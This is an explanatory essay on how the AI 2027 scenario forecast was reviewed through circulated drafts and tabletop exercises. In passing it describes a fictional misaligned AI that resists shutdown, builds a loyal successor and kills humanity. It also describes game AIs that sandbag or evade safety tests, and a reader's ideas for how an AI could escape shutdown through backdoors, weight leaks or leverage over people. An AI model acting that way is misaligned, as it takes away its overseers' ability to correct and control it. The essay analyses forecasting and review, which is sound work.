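# How AI 2027 was reviewed before publication: draft circulation and tabletop exercises in scenario forecasting

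## What AI 2027 is and how it was written and reviewed

AI 2027 is a long story, with specific dates, about how AI more capable than any human might arrive and what might follow. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the organisation, had worked on governance at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and left in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story reached readers well outside the usual audience for such work. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

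*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and start to speed up the company's own research. In early 2027 OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. Around the same time, China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By the end of that year, AI systems have taken over the research and are better than the best humans at every mental task. Warning signs suggest that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company does not slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design,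 the AI does what its overseers want, and the committee ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo calls this kind of writing a scenario forecast, meaning a dated, detailed story of how the future might go, offered as its authors' best guess. Being a best guess distinguishes it from a novel and from the sets of contrasting futures that some planners draw up. CFG, a European think tank, wrote a set of that kind on the same subject.

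AI 2027 is a best guess, but any story this detailed will be wrong in most of its details. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo called it one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to the team. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast with Filan, Lifland said the team wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in particulars they knew were individually improbable. He put the specific goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. 2027 was roughly the team's mode, the single most likely year, while their medians, the years by which they gave the event a 50% chance, fell somewhat later. This makes the text awkward to review, because a reader who objects that some event is unlikely may be right without having found a mistake.

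### From first draft to publication

AI 2027 is the sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 that ran year by year up to 2026. He told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that he had meant to continue through the arrival of human-level AI, but found 2027 so confusing that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024. He wrote most of it, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around mid-2024, and the three worked on it for roughly nine more months. Dean worked part-time, mainly on computing power and security. Alexander instead dates the start of the project to summer 2024 in *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten. He may be counting from when the larger team came together.

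The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes on its front page how it was written. The authors drafted the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and repeated the process. Kokotajlo later called the discarded version a "practice scenario". It was probably Lifland's early draft or something that grew out of it, and Lifland recalls that many of that draft's features survived into the final text.

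The scenario's first review was arguably the decision to discard a complete draft. Kokotajlo told Frazier that people who write out their expectations in detail often discover that their expectations are inconsistent. Some participants in his scenario-writing workshops had sketched rapid near-term advances followed by a 15-year wait for superintelligence, and then could not explain the wait. An author can catch that kind of error alone, before asking anyone else to read the draft.

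The authors wrote the race ending first and say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the slowdown branch, which took several attempts. It was harder because they wanted things to go well from a rather bad starting position. Lifland told Filan that they tried for a while to write a version with a longer pause, which would not depend on solving the technical problem in two or three months, but could not make its international politics believable.

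By then the group was also running tabletop exercises, role-played simulations in which people act for governments, companies and AI systems while a facilitator decides what happens. An older AI Futures Project page, which must date from between October 2024 and the launch, gives two endings to the exercise's starting situation, informed by what tended to happen in play. The page lists AI 2027 as "forthcoming", so the exercises influenced the scenario while the authors were still writing it.

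Five supplements came out with the scenario, research papers on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Kokotajlo has said that the papers and the story developed side by side for months, with edits passing in both directions. The compute paper came early, and its numbers went straight into the text. Early work on AI goals determined the goals of the AI in the story. The timelines and takeoff papers came later, and Lifland says they mainly explain the team's reasoning, though the takeoff work also helped to space out the milestones.

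The order mattered because some things were hard to change by the end. During the project, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided against it because rewriting would have taken a lot of time, 2027 was still the year he thought most likely, and they thought the implications would be the same. Kokotajlo has said that they would have rewritten it if the timelines model, the calculation in the timelines paper that estimates when a superhuman coder will exist, had made 2027 look implausible. That is a reasonable threshold, but it meant that evidence had to be stronger to change the story late in the project than early on.

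Alexander had been volunteering since October 2024. He told Patel that he first read a "giant, giant spreadsheet". He rewrote several drafts, including the last one, to make them more engaging. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, describes the team honing its predictions for nearly a year and then bringing in a writer. This slightly oversimplifies the process, because Alexander was there for the final six months and the others were still adjusting the takeoff model at the last minute.

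### How many people reviewed it

AI 2027 went through extensive draft review, in which outside readers comment on an unpublished text and the authors are free to accept or ignore the comments. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure built the website, recalled comments from many dozens of people, possibly hundreds, across dozens of revisions in Google Docs. He called it the most intense round of feedback he had seen for any big writing project. Habryka is not a neutral source, but he saw the comments himself.

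Exact numbers are harder to find. AI 2027 gives one set on its front page, the AI Futures Project gives others on its *About Us* page, and Kokotajlo gave another estimate in reply to a reader's comment after publication.

| Where the figure appears | Draft readers | Tabletop exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Front page, AI Futures Project | feedback from over 100 people | approximately 25 |
| About page, credits, AI Futures Project | "hundreds" reviewed the text | more than a dozen, with hundreds of participants |
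| About page, description of the exercise | – | over 30 |
| Older page, AI Futures Project | – | over 100 players, no number of sessions |
| Kokotajlo's reply to a reader | about a hundred | – |

Of the 30 tabletop exercises the group has run, 25 informed the scenario. The group kept offering exercises after the launch, which explains the higher total.

"More than a dozen" is odder. It does not strictly contradict 25, but nobody who had run 25 exercises would naturally describe them that way. Most likely, someone wrote the sentence months earlier and never updated it. The player counts partly support this explanation. Each exercise takes 8 to 14 people, so a dozen would have 96 to 168 players, which fits the "100+ players" on the older page, while 25 would have 200 to 350. But the same sentence in the credits also mentions "hundreds" of different participants, and reaching even 200 would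 take at least 15 full sessions with nobody playing twice. Someone may have updated the number of participants but not the number of exercises.

The website's two figures for draft readers, "over 100" and "hundreds", both refer to the period of writing, which ended in April 2025, so the difference may come from how readers were counted. "Hundreds" could cover everyone who received a draft and looked at it, while "over 100" covers those who sent something back. "Hundreds" could also include people who read parts of the story as players in an exercise. The authors have not said how they counted. The cautious reading is that at least a hundred or so people commented and an unknown number of others read at least some of it.

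These figures don't measure how thoroughly each person reviewed the draft, so someone who fixed a typo counts the same as someone who spent a weekend on the takeoff argument. The front page describes the hundred as including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work, but doesn't indicate how much any of them read. The timelines model drew far fewer readers than the story did.

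### The people on the acknowledgements list

The About page thanks 79 of the reviewers by name, listing only those who agreed to appear. That is most of the reviewers if the total was just over a hundred, but fewer than half if it was 200 or more.

AI 2027 lists no affiliations, so any grouping has to rely on what people were publicly known for in early 2025. The largest recognisable group came from organisations that work on AI risk or fund such work. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt were at Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and Malo Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen had once worked. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith were at Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest funder.

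People from the AI companies appear too, though recent leavers are easier to identify than current employees. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky had just joined Anthropic. Like Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell and Richard Ngo had left OpenAI within the previous year.

The academics named include Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist; the economist Anton Korinek; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of fast AI progress. Helen Toner, Samuel Hammond and Tim Fist came from Washington policy institutes. Matt Chessen is also named, and later in 2025 he was at RAND, a US policy research institute. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about AI crises run there. The list also includes forecasters such as Nuño Sempere and writers such as Zvi Mowshowitz. Many of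 the remaining names are hard for an outsider to recognise.

Kokotajlo described his commenters as coming from companies, nonprofits, academia and government. The list clearly includes people from the first three groups but no obvious serving officials, perhaps only because they preferred not to be listed.

Some of the people thanked were not strictly outsiders. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines paper. Tolga Bilge supplied forecasts for the supplements through FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Andreas Stuhlmüller ran Elicit, where Lifland used to work. The list also leaves out Dean Ball, a policy writer who then expected slower progress and who, according to Kokotajlo, read a draft and liked it. The list is decent evidence that well-informed people, including Marcus, saw the text, but weak evidence of what they thought of it, since readers with serious objections would be thanked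 too.

### How this differs from journal peer review

At an academic journal, an editor who did not write the paper chooses the referees, usually two or three, who report to the editor. The authors have to answer the reports, and the editor can demand changes or reject the paper.

AI 2027 had no editor. The authors chose the readers, received their comments and decided what to do about them, and no reader could have stopped publication. But the authors got far more readers than any journal would recruit, from more lines of work, while the text was still easy to change. Three referees would not have had the expertise to review a story that covers subjects from chip supply to Chinese politics.

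The bigger difference from journal review, for anyone judging from outside, is that the AI Futures Project has not published the drafts, the comments or its responses. Many journals also keep referees' reports private, but an editor has at least read them and requires the authors to respond. Even insiders struggle to reconstruct the record for AI 2027. When a reader asked Habryka whether any reviewer had raised a particular objection to the timelines model, he replied that he didn't know and would have to look through the comments on about ten versions. Kokotajlo's account of which supplement influenced what relies on what he and Lifland remembered when they talked it over.

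AI 2027 launched with a recommendation from one of its reviewers, Bengio, on its front page. The sharpest expert criticism printed that week came from Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whom a New York Times columnist had asked to look at the scenario. Farhadi told him that it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. AI 2027 also invited criticism after publication, offering $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast.

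A climate researcher who read AI 2027 after its release thought its review had been too loose for work seeking so much publicity, since disaster scenarios in climate research usually went through more outside checking. The researcher proposed requiring experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for such a text before release, or at least publishing their commentary beside it. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't know how AI 2027 compared with climate scenarios, but he thought it was much more rigorous than other AI scenarios. He liked the idea of printing critiques alongside the text and said the group might do some version of it next time.

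## Circulating drafts: whom to ask, when and about what

AI 2027 had no editor, so its draft review could only be as good as the readers its authors chose. Different readers can check different parts of such a story. People who work at AI companies know how research is done there, so they can judge whether OpenBrain would have such weak security in early 2026, or whether AI assistants could make its research go 50% faster. But they can't share internal figures. When Lifland helped run a scenario-writing workshop in 2024 that included people from industry, the organisers stated that nobody had used proprietary information. A lab employee's comment is therefore mostly a judgement that something sounds right or wrong, which the authors have to take on trust.

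Policy people can check how governments behave. In AI 2027, China starts merging its best AI researchers into a single collective in mid-2026 and finishes within about a year. A China specialist might object to that, while a machine learning researcher probably wouldn't notice it. Forecasters can check whether the trends support the dates and whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. Sceptics question what everyone else takes for granted. A reader who already expects AI to speed up its own development will argue about how fast, and is less likely to ask why it should happen at all.

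### Readers from the authors' own circle

Many of AI 2027's named readers worked in the authors' own field, where people tend to share assumptions. Lifland's own forecasts illustrate how those assumptions spread. In 2021 he expected transformative AI around 2060, and he discounted shorter estimates from people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AI soon. By January 2024 his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can, was 2038, and by the middle of that year it was 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made the last change, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Learning from colleagues is fine, but if the same colleagues then review the draft and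 agree with it, their agreement adds little, because the author has already taken their views into account.

When a climate researcher questioned the scenario's review, Kokotajlo replied that Gary Marcus had read a draft and liked it. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, however, Marcus wrote that he had read "a little piece of it in draft", and he called the published scenario a work of fiction, not a work of science.

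Both accounts may be true. Marcus found the writing vivid and approved of the attempt to shake people out of their passivity about AI. He wrote that he had liked AI 2027 at first, despite his objections, so he may well have said something kind about the part he saw. But liking a passage doesn't mean accepting the forecast, and Kokotajlo brought up Marcus's reaction in a discussion about how carefully outsiders had checked the work.

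Marcus's main objections would have been hard to make from a short excerpt. He argued that everything later in the story depends on OpenBrain having an AI that is great at AI research by the end of 2025, so any delay there would delay the rest. He also found no real explanation of how each AI leads to the next. The second major model, Agent-2, improves largely by training on data that other AIs generate. Marcus accepted that this works for maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but said that nobody knows how to do it for questions like the effect of a tariff on the world economy. He found the timelines supplement thoughtful, but thought it showed only that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027. Only one of its three forecasts gave that at least a 50% chance.

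He was less convincing when he estimated the probability of the whole story. He assumed that it needed eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. But the events are not independent, since an AI that makes one breakthrough would help with the next, and almost any detailed story would fail the same test. AI 2027 could have answered that criticism in a paragraph. His complaint about missing steps would have taken substantial work to address, and AI 2027 would have benefited from receiving it in 2024.

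### What a name in the acknowledgements shows

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the website before launch and offered what he called minor notes. He was a friendly reader who had played the tabletop exercise and had made the project his top choice when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk. His disagreements were not necessarily minor, though. In the post where he described his review, he said that he lacked the bandwidth to set them all out and might do so in a later post.

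David Abecassis contributed much more. The AI Futures Project thanks him and Lisa Thiergart for early ideas and feedback, and links to an alternative branch he wrote. A reader who writes a branch has to work out what would happen instead, which is harder than saying an event seems unlikely. The branch also gives the authors a version to compare with their own.

Abecassis, however, is on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Larsen's former employer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous AI progress, so he already agreed with AI 2027 that superhuman AI might be close and could be catastrophic.

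The project later tried to get more alternatives by offering $2,500 for a high-quality one. Lifland told Filan that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. This is weak evidence that it's easier to get a good alternative from an early collaborator than from an open competition.

Marcus and Mowshowitz appear in the same alphabetical list on the site, which doesn't show that one read a little piece and the other reviewed the website. A name there shows only that the person saw some of the text, not which version it was or whether the authors changed anything as a result. In his printed recommendation, Bengio praised the scenario for helping people notice important questions and added that nobody has a crystal ball, but he didn't endorse the dates.

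The list at least includes people who disagree sharply. Marcus and Brundage, both on it, have a public bet about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. If AI 2027 had included a line approved by each reader on what they had read and where they disagreed, outsiders could have learned something from having both men on the list.

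Asking more sceptics to review drafts would probably not have changed the forecast much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it work together for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments, and both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds.

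If debate rarely converts either side, authors should ask sceptics to show exactly where they disagree. The AI 2027 team did this with two critics after publication, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are computer scientists who think AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both sides agreed that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, don't translate directly into usefulness at work, but they disagreed about the size of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an AI could be superhuman at fixing the software bugs in a well-known benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Neither is on AI 2027's acknowledgements list. If the team had held that conversation during drafting, it would have known which part of the timelines argument most needed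 support.

### Asking before the dates are fixed

A good comment may arrive too late to use. Kokotajlo said that the team had a full draft in December 2024 and then spent months revising it in response to feedback. That draft already tied the main events to particular months. Lifland told Filan that the numbers for computing power were fairly easy to adjust after the team had written the story. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making AI improve twice as fast or half as fast once it could automate coding, would have been a lot of work.

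Meanwhile, the authors' own forecasts kept changing. The AI Futures Project has published a history of their medians for AGI.

| Date | Stage of the project | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | starting the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Larsen joins | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | full draft finished | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | editing | 2028 | – |
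| April 2025 | publication | 2028 | 2031 |

The two started 11 years apart and ended three years apart. Kokotajlo changed his forecast once, about two months after the team had finished the draft and two months before the launch. He said the main reason was an argument Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the timelines supplement, though disappointing gains from training ever larger models had probably made him more receptive to it. So the strongest reason to move the story came from inside the team, when moving it would already have taken a lot of work.

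The team kept 2027, largely to avoid rewriting the story. Kokotajlo also argued that a one-year delay didn't really change any of the implications, but that seems hasty. In the story, a whistleblower exposes OpenBrain's misaligned AI in October 2027, and the committee then has to decide whether to slow down. With a one-year delay, the scandal would have broken within weeks of a US presidential election, and the politics could have gone quite differently. Still, the decision to keep 2027 was defensible, because forecasts keep changing and a team that rewrote its story after every change would never publish.

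The authors kept the year, so they needed to make clear that it was not their median. They wrote in the front page's first footnote that their medians were somewhat later than the story's date and that the story showed something like their mode, but they gave no years there. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter cited the footnote as proof that the authors had been open, then recalled that it left out Kokotajlo's median of 2028. Kokotajlo mentioned his later median in interviews, but many people who heard about AI 2027 would have seen neither the interviews nor the footnote.

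In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published six days after the launch, Max Harms predicted a backlash over the date and wished the caveat had been more prominent. Harms himself thought humans would most likely lose control of AI in 2028, so he was not writing as a sceptic. His comment, unlike an objection to the date itself, would have been easy to act on even the day before the launch.

AI 2027 added a clearer note to its front page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The note repeated the point about modes and medians and stated that its authors didn't know when AGI would arrive. When they published a new timelines model a few weeks later, several outlets still wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from the Guardian, described him as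 rolling back his "timeline for AI doom".

The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared its old mode with its new medians and had presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The reporters were partly right, because Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Readers naturally measured the change from 2027, since that year was in the title. The group's forecasts have since become slightly shorter again, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

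### The title

The team chose the title through discussion and a survey. Kokotajlo ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, named after his 2021 post, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He recalls that colleagues had by then persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. Even his third choice came with a proposed web address that included 2027. He now thinks only that third choice would have been better than "AI 2027".

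Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, disliked the title "AI 2027" as soon as he saw it. He later wrote that it traded credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He didn't tell the authors because he didn't expect it to make a difference. He had been telling people for years to stop swapping predictions about when AI would arrive, but they hadn't stopped.

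Kokotajlo was surprised. He replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on for advice, wanted his views and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky accepted that staying silent may have been a mistake.

Kokotajlo is probably right that an objection to the title would have worked, because a title is much easier to change than a plot and he wasn't attached to this one. Still, this is easy to say afterwards, and the team had already talked itself into including the year. Habryka, who thought he had some influence on the project, also said that such an objection would not have been pointless, although he disagreed with Yudkowsky about the title itself. He thought people who believe AI will arrive that soon should say so loudly, so that everyone can see if they were wrong. Other commenters thought that a different title would have drawn less attention, or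 that "AI 2029" would have been no safer if progress turned out to be slow. Lifland told Filan that the name made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many readers came away believing that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the team's message.

The authors had not yet picked a title when they interviewed Yudkowsky, so they would have had to go back to him to ask about it. An early interview is a good time to ask about the date and the main events, but authors can only test the title and front page near the end. They also need to ask about the title directly, because someone reading a long draft will comment on the draft and may assume the title is settled. The authors could have asked a few of the last readers to look at the front page for a minute and then say what year the team was predicting.

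### A more structured way to get comments

In March 2024, Lifland and Charlie Griffin reported on a workshop that used a more careful method than collecting margin comments. Each participant first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then formed groups of three to read, discuss and revise one another's scenarios. The organisers asked them to suppose that another person's scenario had come true up to a certain stage, and to give their own median estimate of when superintelligence would then arrive. They asked similar questions about the chance that humans lose power and the chance of a good future. The last session was for open discussion and further revision.

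The question about medians helps show where a reader disagrees with the authors. Suppose a reader of AI 2027 expects superintelligence in 2045. If everything in the story up to the end of 2026 came true, she might still say 2045. If the superhuman coder then arrived in March 2027, she might say 2029. Her main disagreement is about whether AI can get that good at coding so soon. Another reader might still say 2040 after the superhuman coder arrived, which would mean he doubts the rapid progress that follows it. Without the question, both might have just written "too fast" in the margin, and the authors would not have known which argument to fix.

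The method also works even though every detailed scenario is improbable, because readers can answer the question without believing that the earlier stages will happen. Marcus, who thought the whole sequence extremely unlikely, could still have said what he would expect if the first few stages happened.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time, but they generally got more out of writing their own scenarios than discussing them. Lifland thought the workshop's main value was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do.

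Dean and a colleague later ran a modified version for a student AI safety group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and small groups. They dropped the step in which people estimated the chances of superintelligence and disaster by the end of one another's scenarios, and thought the session was better without it. They also asked for forecasts on seven AI benchmarks, but decided afterwards that about three would have been enough. Participants seem to have limited patience for estimating probabilities, so someone adapting the method for a draft review should probably ask for medians at only two or three points in the story. The method also takes most of a day, so it is practical for perhaps a dozen readers but not for a hundred.

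## Using tabletop exercises to test the story

A tabletop exercise also works well with about a dozen people, who act out the scenario instead of commenting on it. The AI Futures Project's version lasts about four hours.

### How a session runs

The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China has stolen its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team thought governments probably wouldn't intervene in a big way before a company had automated its research engineers, and that no company's security was likely to stop China in the near future. After April 2027, it expected governments to consider extreme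 moves.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for a 2026 session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes how the game works. The roles are the US government, the leading AI company's leadership and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Players try to act as their character realistically would. Turns last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months each. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. By 2026 the game's starting date had moved to January 2028, and the starting AI was a little weaker, matching the company's best engineers at coding instead of beating them.

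Most games end with superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project. In some, governments fail to react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. Neither of AI 2027's published endings includes a world war. The group gives no numbers for how often each of these happened.

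### Two players' accounts

Steven Adler, one of the former OpenAI employees on the acknowledgements list, described his game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025). A dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US president and his chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice for its values, and the roll went badly, giving him an AI that would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

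The game changed how Adler thinks about AI risk, as his title indicates, and he valued seeing what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. He also noticed that because he is not a superintelligence, his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A win for the AI player is therefore more informative than a loss, which may only reflect that a human was playing. A win means that even a person could find a plan good enough to beat the other players, at least under that facilitator's rulings.

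The organisers of Adler's game settled in advance much of what readers of AI 2027 argue about. AI abilities grew at the scenario's pace, and dice determined the AI's values. The game therefore couldn't test whether progress would be that fast or whether training would produce an AI like his. It could only explore what people might do if both happened.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, compared two later games in 2026. In the first, the US government was more competent and much more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, but it refused to accept American dominance in AI. The other players acted roughly as they expected their characters to act, and the AIs won easily.

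Kwa concluded that China has much less power than the US to bring about a pause. In the game where the US proposed one, China would happily accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, since otherwise the US would probably win the race. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the US. In "Optimal China", where China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time.

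Each kind of game was played once, and the random draw of the AI's goals could have decided either result. The organisers had also chosen which government was worried and given the US its lead, so the first game is no evidence of whether a real US government would seek a pause. Kwa's argument about bargaining power is more useful than the scores, because a reader can assess it without trusting the game.

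Kwa also came away with a research problem, as he knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion. In "Optimal China", the AI companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Persuasion mattered a lot in the game because every important character was taking advice from AIs by that point, though Kwa wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive.

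### What play adds to comments on a draft

In a tabletop exercise, other people play actors such as China or the AI and try to get what those actors want, so they may find moves that an author working alone never considered. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build much smarter successors because they didn't think they could control them. In AI 2027, however, the misaligned Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. When a player refuses to do that, the author has a good reason to explain why Agent-4 was so confident that it could control its successor.

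In another story from the games, which a commenter had heard second-hand, the AI was on the humans' side, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever the Western players tried to get more out of it, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition. A reader commenting on a draft would be unlikely to come up with this scenario.

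Games can also test whether people in a role would act as the draft describes. If the president hesitates for months in the draft, but player after player nationalises the company in the first turn, the author needs to explain the difference. This test works only if the players understand the people they are playing. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this problem in a two-hour exercise by having three of its researchers play themselves. They kept their current priorities and pretended to have AIs with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning AIs that could complete tasks that take a skilled person about that long. A game about superpowers can't usually include the real president, but the AI Futures Project has had players who were congressional staff or researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they could play roles close to their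 own jobs.

No scene in AI 2027 seems to have a documented origin in a particular game. The AI Futures Project lists wargames among the scenario's inputs, alongside trend extrapolation and expert feedback, and its older page linked two endings to what tended to happen in play. Neither statement identifies an event that the authors added or changed because of a game. This is a pity, because the games cover the part of the story with the least other support. The exercise starts after the end of 2026, and the authors describe their forecast up to that point as much better grounded than the rest, since it relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores.

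The closest thing to a documented link between the games and the story is an exchange after publication. A reader asked why Agent-4 does so little to save itself in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain shuts it down. The reader suggested that it could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked damaging information about people who wanted to slow down. A member of the team replied that none of this had happened in the group's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, but accepted that these strategies were plausible and called the objection the best so far. One reader had found moves that the players in all those sessions had missed, so a team shouldn't leave a move out of its story just because nobody tried it in a game.

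### Repeated outcomes

A game that follows the pace of AI 2027 will usually reach superintelligence unless the players stop it, so if most of some 25 games end that way, they are weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be. In the scenario, AI goes from a superhuman coder to beating the best humans at every mental task in about eight months, and eight half-hour turns of at least a month each cover that period. The cyberattacks are also unsurprising, since China has already stolen an AI when the game starts. The outcomes that vary, such as war over Taiwan, are more interesting because they depend more on what the players do.

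Adapting the exercise to another subject doesn't make it independent of the original either. In 2025 an animal-welfare group adapted it to test its movement's strategies, with early guidance from the AI Futures Project. The group ran the original once, wrote its own scenario, and then played a version with 19 movement leaders in Warsaw. The endgames kept converging on escalation between the US and China. The organisers had kept the AI race and much of the original format, though they wrote a new opening about chicken farming in 2029. They cautioned that the results were not a prediction and said that next time they would push players to spend more of their actions on animals.

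The players are not a random sample, since people who spend an afternoon role-playing the arrival of superhuman AI probably already take the idea seriously. The results also depend heavily on the facilitator's judgement. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one player compared a 1.5-hour game with an AI Futures Project game that had lasted more than six hours, and thought they might have learned about as much from each. In both games, the player wished that creative strategies would get a realistic response instead of a quick ruling from a busy facilitator. This is one person's impression, but if others share it, a team would learn more from four short games with different openings than from one long one.

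Outsiders also have little to examine. Kwa didn't reveal his role or his fellow players because the game was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The rule makes it easier for officials and company staff to take part, but the public hears mostly anecdotes, and people tend to retell the funny or surprising ones. Nobody can check the outcomes against reality for years, either. A team could partly address this by running a past crisis under the same game rules and comparing the result with what happened.

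### The 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a similar game developed by researchers in Cambridge and Oxford, has a much fuller public record. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. During a turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible AI advances, and it can keep either choice secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

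After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the main events, any changes to the rules and the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements. Facilitators did this for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, a colleague who hadn't run any of the games gave each of the three facilitators the forms they had filled in, as a reminder. The facilitators listed their lessons separately, then combined them. This procedure was sensible, but for many of the games it relied largely on memory.

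The facilitators saw companies race each other in almost every game where research was public. Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party cheated. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories because it needed computing power. Players also commonly stole model weights or research secrets, which gives some support to the opening of AI 2027 because the organisers hadn't scripted the thefts.

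Some of the other patterns came partly from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the facilitators then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. The facilitators also found that nationalising AI companies was harder in the US than in China, but the designers had made American attempts pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the games don't provide separate evidence for them.

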